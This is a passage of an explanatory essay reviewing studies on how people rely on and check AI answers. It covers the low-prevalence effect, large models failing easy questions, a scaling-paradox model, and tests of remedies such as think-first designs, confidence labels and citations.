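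The researchers labelled a fifth of the participants "Dependency Developers" because they gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. One participant said the chatbot had stressed checking several sources but had taught them little about examining the images.

A fifth of 67 is only about 13 people, and the study used about 50 news items, so the 15-point fall could partly reflect harder items or fading interest. The study also tested whether people could recognise fake news, not a chatbot's errors. Still, many checks depend on the same kind of judgement. If relying on AI weakens that judgement, d in the checking rule would fall, and a user whose beliefs about AI were becoming more accurate could still find fewer errors.

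MIT News reports that participants later did better on their own if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, although the questions slowed them down at the time.

### Larger models that still failed easy questions

The other hope is that better models will leave users less to check. This would help most if models first became perfectly reliable on easy questions, because users could then stop checking those answers. Earlier models did not improve this way. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reordering a list. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how likely people thought an average person was to fail it.

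Larger models, and models with more training in following instructions, gave more right answers. They failed more often on questions that people considered hard, so human difficulty helped predict where errors were more likely, but it did not reliably identify questions the models would get right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty and showed no clear improvement on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. The researchers describe models that could add numbers with 50 digits or more but might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92".

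The models' failures also became harder to recognise. Early models often gave no usable answer, which at least alerted the user to the problem. Later ones nearly always gave a plausible answer, even when it was wrong. In a separate study by Zhou and colleagues, people asked to judge models' answers often accepted wrong ones. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check, were the only questions on which models rarely gave wrong answers that people then accepted. People could recognise that a question was hard, but they were no more likely to reject the answer.

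#### Evidence on later models

These models are now outdated, and the researchers had excluded any that used external tools or more sophisticated reasoning. They later published dozens of examples of similar failures from newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering. These examples are anecdotal and come from 2024 models, so they show that such failures still happened but not how often.

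Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The 23 models in *Artificial Effort* made no mistakes on an addition task but struggled to count zeros, so only one of these two easy tasks had become safe. Some newer models also decline to answer more often, a kind of caution that the older models had lost. When Topaz and colleagues asked for references, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the time.

Models can also be inconsistent from one attempt to the next. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of AI tools for medical assessment, ran 12 models three times each. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed to complete it on at least one run. A user who tried such a model only once could easily have thought it completely reliable. These failures are less dangerous than plausible wrong answers, though, because they are easy to notice.

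Even experts still miss many errors in AI output. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that evaluates teaching videos. When the researchers planted errors in the system's judgements, experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgements. This supports the earlier finding about human supervision, but not the one about easy questions, because the researchers chose where to put the errors.

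### Why people miss rare errors

As errors become rarer, people may also become worse at catching those that remain. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. They have mostly studied it in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

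People may miss a target in plain view because they can't tell it from its surroundings (low sensitivity) or because they want more evidence before saying it is there (a strict criterion). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test which changes when targets become rare. People's criterion became much stricter, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity did not clearly change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

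Attention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

Asking several people to check doesn't always solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining judgements usually reduced the share of targets people missed. But in one experiment where only 10% of the items were targets, adding more judgements increased that share. If most people miss a target, a majority vote will miss it too.

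These results may not apply fully to people reading a chatbot's answers. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite, counting borderline cases as members of the rare category. Without feedback, a chatbot user might likewise become stricter about trivial faults as serious errors disappear.

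People can also rely too little on good automation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement justified.

### Fewer errors and a smaller share caught

A user who catches a smaller share of errors may still be much better off. In the earlier example, a missed error wastes an hour, and a six-minute check that catches four errors in five is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 12.5%. Suppose the error rate falls from 20% to 2%.

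| | Old model, every answer checked | New model, every answer checked | New model, no answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of errors missed | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Errors missed | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| Hours spent checking | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Hours lost to missed errors | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| Total hours lost | 140 | 108 | 20 |

In the middle column, the low-prevalence effect doubles the share of errors that the user misses, but the number of missed errors still falls from 40 to eight. In the last column, the user sensibly stops checking because the error rate is below 12.5%. They miss every error but still lose 120 fewer hours than with the old model. The number of misses also falls in the figures from Wolfe and colleagues, although the miss rate rises. In 1,000 images, missing 7% of 500 targets means 35 misses, while missing 30%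 of ten targets means three.

So a rising share of missed errors does not by itself show that people are using AI badly. But total harm can rise if people use the better model for more things. If the user in the last column got ten times as many answers and checked none of them, they would miss 200 errors, five times as many as with the old model. According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who have used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% in less than two years, so growth in use could offset much of the improvement.

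Harm can also increase if users trust the better model with more important work. If a missed error wastes ten hours instead of one, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 1.25%. A user who had stopped checking when the stakes were lower would lose 200 hours to 20 missed errors.

Rarer errors also give users fewer chances to learn where a system fails. In the assembly-line game with updates, players encountered about 15 errors in the first 75 rounds. At an error rate of 2%, a user would need about 750 answers to encounter as many errors and longer to notice them, and the developer may have released another model by then.

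### When better AI makes joint results worse

In those examples, the harm grew because people used AI more or trusted it with more important work. Better AI can also make joint results worse when the worker overrates it, which Qi and Wang call the scaling paradox.

In their model, the AI completes a project successfully with probability 1 − e<sup>−αs</sup>. Here s is the AI's scale, which covers things such as its size and computing power, and α is how effectively scale translates into success on this kind of work. The worker then spends time t reviewing the result, and if it is wrong, corrects it with probability 1 − e<sup>−t</sup>. A project fails only if both the AI and the worker fail. If each project also takes a fixed time t<sub>0</sub> to set up, a worker with total time C can expect

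(1 − e<sup>−αs−t</sup>) × C / (t + t<sub>0</sub>)

successful projects. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows s but has to guess α, and chooses the t that would be best if the guess were right.

The table below applies this formula to a worker who has 100 hours and needs one hour to set up each project. An hour of review corrects about 63% of the AI's failures. Overrating the AI here means believing α is three times its true value, and underrating it means believing α is a third of its true value.

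| AI's success rate on its own | Successful projects, accurate worker | Successful projects, worker who overrates the AI | Successful projects, worker who underrates the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 33.4 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 22.6 | 35.2 |
| 30% | 38.5 | 30.0 | 37.3 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 43.1 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 10% to 20%, the worker who overrates it completes about ten fewer successful projects and does worse than without AI. This worker thinks the better AI succeeds 49% of the time, so they cut their review from about 40 minutes per project to less than three. They start many more projects, but most of them fail.

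The paradox disappears as the AI keeps improving. Once the AI succeeds half the time, even a worker who judges it accurately would do best in this example to skip the review and start another project, so overrating the AI no longer does any harm and underrating it becomes the worse mistake. The paradox also requires a large enough error. If the worker overrates the AI only slightly, joint results may never fall.

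The model also assumes that the worker overrates the AI by the same factor however much it improves. Qi and Wang defend this by arguing that people use the same AI for very different tasks, which makes feedback hard to interpret, and that developers release new models faster than people can learn about the old ones. But a worker whose success rate suddenly fell from 54% to 24%, as it does here, would probably notice that something was wrong if the failures were visible. The paradox is more plausible when failures go unnoticed, as invented references often do.

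## Which remedies move checking to where the errors are

Researchers have also tried to correct the mismatch on purpose. Telling people where AI fails helps test the belief explanation, making them think before they see its answer helps test the effort explanation, and adding signs of confidence and sources helps test the presentation explanation.

The tests are imperfect because a remedy can work for a reason its designers didn't intend. For example, people who have to answer before seeing the AI's answer put in more effort, but they also find out when the two answers disagree, which gives them a reason to doubt the AI's answer to that particular question.

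So far, making people think first has most clearly reduced the number of wrong answers they accept, though it also seems to make them reject some right ones. Notes about where an AI fails can help without lowering trust in it, but the evidence is thin. Confidence labels mostly raise or lower trust in right and wrong answers alike.

### Better aim or general distrust

A remedy that makes people accept fewer wrong answers may only have made them more suspicious of all answers. For example, a user who receives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones might accept 72 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. After reading an alarming news story about chatbots, the user might accept only 56 right answers and 12 wrong ones, avoiding four errors but rejecting 16 more right answers. If the user instead learned which answers were risky, they might still accept 72 right answers but only eight wrong ones.

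The two changes affect acceptance rates differently. At first, the user accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a gap of ten points. The news story makes the user more distrustful in general, so both rates fall by 20 points and the gap stays the same. Learning which answers are risky makes the user better at choosing what to check, so the gap widens to 50 points.

No one has tested whether Liao and Sundar's verification button moves checking to where the errors are. Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" label also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general.

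Most of the experiments below recorded which answers people accepted, not which ones they checked, and some gave people no way to check. In everyday life, someone who doubts a right answer can look it up and confirm it, losing only a few minutes. Rejecting a right answer in these experiments therefore roughly corresponds to making an unnecessary check, and accepting a wrong answer to skipping a necessary one.

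### Telling people where AI fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested the most direct remedy for wrong beliefs, which is to tell people where the AI often errs. In the study, 225 online workers each classified 30 items in one of three tasks: telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, naming what a satellite photo showed, or naming a species of bird. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and the rest saw the answers plus a short note whenever an item was of a type that the AI often got wrong. For example, they might read that the AI was only 20% accurate for items of this type.

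The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, so the researchers could decide where it failed. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only two of five in one weak group and one of five in the other.

The notes on where the AI was weak worked best on photos of two similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these photos than people who worked alone, because they tended to trust the AI. People who also saw the notes did significantly better than those who saw only the answers, because the notes let them correct the AI's mistakes.

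The other weak groups showed no clear benefit. In the satellite task, people were right about 90% of the time without help and could already spot the AI's mistakes. In the review task, Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people may have known the AI was probably wrong but not what to do about it. Yet a review could only be real or fake, so reversing the AI's answer on all ten marked reviews would have given people seven right answers, compared with three if they had followed it.

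Overall, people with the notes were more accurate than people without AI in the review and bird tasks, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw the AI's answers without notes. The second comparison is the one that tests the remedy. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The notes did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. On the unmarked items, where the AI was 95% accurate, people with notes seemed to rely on it slightly more than people who saw only its answers, although the researchers report that the difference was not significant. If the difference is real, telling people which answers are risky also lets them worry less about the others.

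#### Physicians with 20 hours of training

A note beside a particular answer is much easier to use than a general lesson, which the reader has to remember and apply. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

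In an experiment in the summer of 2025, physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional medical resources as they saw fit. A random half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

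| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

If the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for diagnostic reasoning. But the physicians didn't follow every error. If they had, at most half their first-choice diagnoses would have been right.

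The trial gives good reason to doubt that a general course protects people from wrong advice. But it can't show that the course was useless, because it randomized only the errors. Every participant had taken the course, and physicians without it might have done even worse. The averages also combine cases with and without planted errors, so they don't show whether physicians became suspicious of good advice too.

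The trial is a weaker test of the belief explanation than it looks. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the errors probably had little to do with ChatGPT's real weak points. Even a physician who knew exactly where ChatGPT fails would have had no reason to suspect those three cases more than the others. A fairer test would leave the model's own errors in place and teach half the participants which kinds of cases it tends to get wrong.

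### Making people think first

People tend to defer more to an AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports this in both laypeople and physicians. One way to prevent it is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think at the moment they decide.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such steps. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. In the forced-thinking designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, choose an answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. In the ordinary designs,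 the suggestion and explanation appeared at once, and one of these designs also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove. The estimates in the second row follow from the researchers' averages.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
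| Followed the AI when it was right (estimate) | 72% | 67% | Not applicable |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Thinking first made people follow far fewer wrong suggestions and probably slightly fewer right ones. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong suggestions grew from about eight percentage points to about 19, so they seem to have become better at telling the two apart, as well as somewhat more distrustful in general. But they were no more accurate overall, because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, and a small loss on the right ones cancelled out most of a large gain on the wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, people who thought first still did much worse than people without the AI.

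The benefit was less clear on a stricter measure, which counted people as following a wrong suggestion only if they chose both of the AI's ingredients. That rate fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Making people think first reduced their satisfaction only slightly on average. On a five-point scale, they rated the system as more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64). They also gave slightly lower ratings for trust (3.72, compared with 3.91) and for wanting to use it often (3.62, compared with 3.78), but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people handled the AI's errors best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

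Making people think first helped most among those who enjoy demanding mental work, who followed 57% of wrong suggestions with this step and 77% without it. Among everyone else, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not a significant change. But the people who benefited most also trusted and liked these designs significantly less, so they may be the most likely to turn the step off.

#### Newer experiments with language models

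Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested similar friction with advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants each answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw the advice and answered again. The researchers arranged for people to see good and bad advice about equally often.

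One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out the answer themselves. A third saw advice with uncertain words highlighted in red and pink, and a fourth saw advice with a reminder to verify the information. The researchers counted only the cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. The last two columns below apply their results for the logic questions to 100 such cases, counting both wrong advice that people followed and right advice that they rejected.

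| Type of advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Poor decisions if half the advice is wrong | Poor decisions if a tenth is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% | 45 | 36 |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 42% | 40 | 42 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 43 | 47 |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 37 | 31 |

When the final answer was missing, people followed wrong advice significantly less often. They may also have rejected right advice more often, though that difference could be due to chance. With the jars, the increase in rejected good advice was clearer. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, people followed 57% of the bad advice, down from 85%, but ignored 33% of the good advice, up from 9%. The gap between following good and bad advice hardly changed, so the drop in following mostly reflected general distrust, or reluctance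 to do the arithmetic.

The last two columns show how much the value of distrust depends on how often the AI is wrong. Leaving out the answer reduces poor decisions if half the advice is wrong, but increases them if only a tenth is wrong and people behave the same way. Experiments that plant many errors therefore make distrust look more useful than it would be with a reliable chatbot.

Everyone in this experiment answered alone first, so it doesn't test whether that step helps. *AI Consilium* (Everett et al., 2026) comes closer to testing this. In that trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. So doctors don't have to think first to benefit from AI, but we can't tell from average performance whether the order affected how many of the AI's errors they caught.

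#### Cheaper checks

The effort explanation also predicts that people will check more when checking is easier, and experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues give this some support. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which people often didn't check sources behind clickable links but engaged more with evidence that opened inside the page.

In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight young AI users, participants wanted to see the exact passage that supported a claim instead of having to search a whole article for it. One said they would probably skip the source if they were in a rush. Quoting the passage could make references much quicker to check, as long as the quote comes from the source. In another study that Warren and colleagues cite, people who checked sources were better at deciding when to rely on an AI, but they still accepted some wrong answers.

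### Changing how answers look

Bo and colleagues tested highlighting, which seems a natural remedy for fluent prose because it marks the words that deserve attention. On the logic questions, it mostly increased general distrust. People followed fewer wrong answers, but they also seemed to follow fewer right ones, and the gap between the two widened only from ten points to 14. People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

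Because the method marked words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability, it could mark words in true statements and miss false statements made up entirely of likely words.

Surprisingly, the reminder to verify did better, even though it was the same sentence under every piece of advice and so contained no information about which advice was wrong. People who saw it followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, and the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew from ten points to 27. The reminder may have made them read more carefully, although they spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't see it.

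This result may also be due to chance. The researchers made twelve comparisons on their main measure of good reliance, testing each of the three remedies on the logic questions and on the jars scored three ways. This was the only significant result (p = 0.04), and the reminder did not clearly improve that measure for the jars. The researchers also point out that people may stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

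Explanations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

#### Signs of confidence and sources

In the American survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, and 77% said the same of legal advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer. Only 10% thought chatbots gave them very much help in judging whether a response was trustworthy.

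The researchers then tested several "factuality indicators", signs meant to help people judge whether an answer is true. They showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one question and its answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions of the answer were wrong. For example, one advised watering the plant every day. Some participants saw a high or low confidence rating, in words or as a percentage. Others saw icons for sources, sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator.

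On a five-point scale, people rated answers with a high-confidence indicator as only slightly more accurate than those with a low-confidence one (3.77 against 3.62). They rated right answers above wrong ones by almost exactly the same amount, so the indicator affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

The effect of the confidence level did not clearly depend on whether the answer was right. People just believed the answer slightly more or less, rather than using the indicator to look more closely and find the errors themselves. Such an indicator can direct checking toward errors only if it is accurate, like the matched wording in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

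The kind of indicator had little effect on people's ratings, which often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator. Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact, but people in the experiment trusted answers with percentages slightly less than answers with a label in words. The experiment measured only impressions of a screenshot. Nobody had to act on the answer or had a chance to check it, so the experiment can't show whether a low-confidence label would lead someone to look up the dose of a drug.

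### When the indicator is wrong

An inaccurate indicator of which answers are doubtful can be worse than none. Suppose 20 of a user's 100 answers are wrong, and the user has time to check 20 and catches 80% of the errors in the answers they check. Checking at random would find 3.2 errors on average. If an indicator marks 20 answers as doubtful and 12 of them are wrong, checking those would find 9.6. If only two of them are wrong, it would find 1.6, because the marked answers are then less likely to be wrong than the unmarked ones.

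An accurate indicator can do similar damage if people misunderstand it. Warren and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

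Interviewees expected to forgive low confidence in a right answer, but not high confidence in a wrong one. One said they would be "very mad" and would probably stop using AI. The experiment tested this by telling people whether the answer was right. Their trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when it was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Overall, trust fell more with a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points) than with a low-confidence one (0.41), but this difference was small compared with the effect of the error itself. If people aren't told that an answer was wrong, they may go on trusting the indicator.

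Citations can mislead people in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer.

| | No citation judged to support the answer | At least one judged to support it |
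|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after being wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Gave in to wrong advice after being right | 8% | 65% |

Physicians trusted both right and wrong advice much more when its citations seemed to support it. They also distinguished right advice from wrong less well, since the gap in trust between the two was 12 points with such citations and 26 points without them. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the source. Still, these physicians had read the sources closely enough to judge them, and they gave up right answers for wrong ones anyway.

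Warren and colleagues suggest that indicators should lean towards low confidence, because following wrong advice usually does more harm than ignoring good advice. That makes sense for drug doses, but an indicator that shows low confidence in nearly every answer would not help users choose which ones to check.
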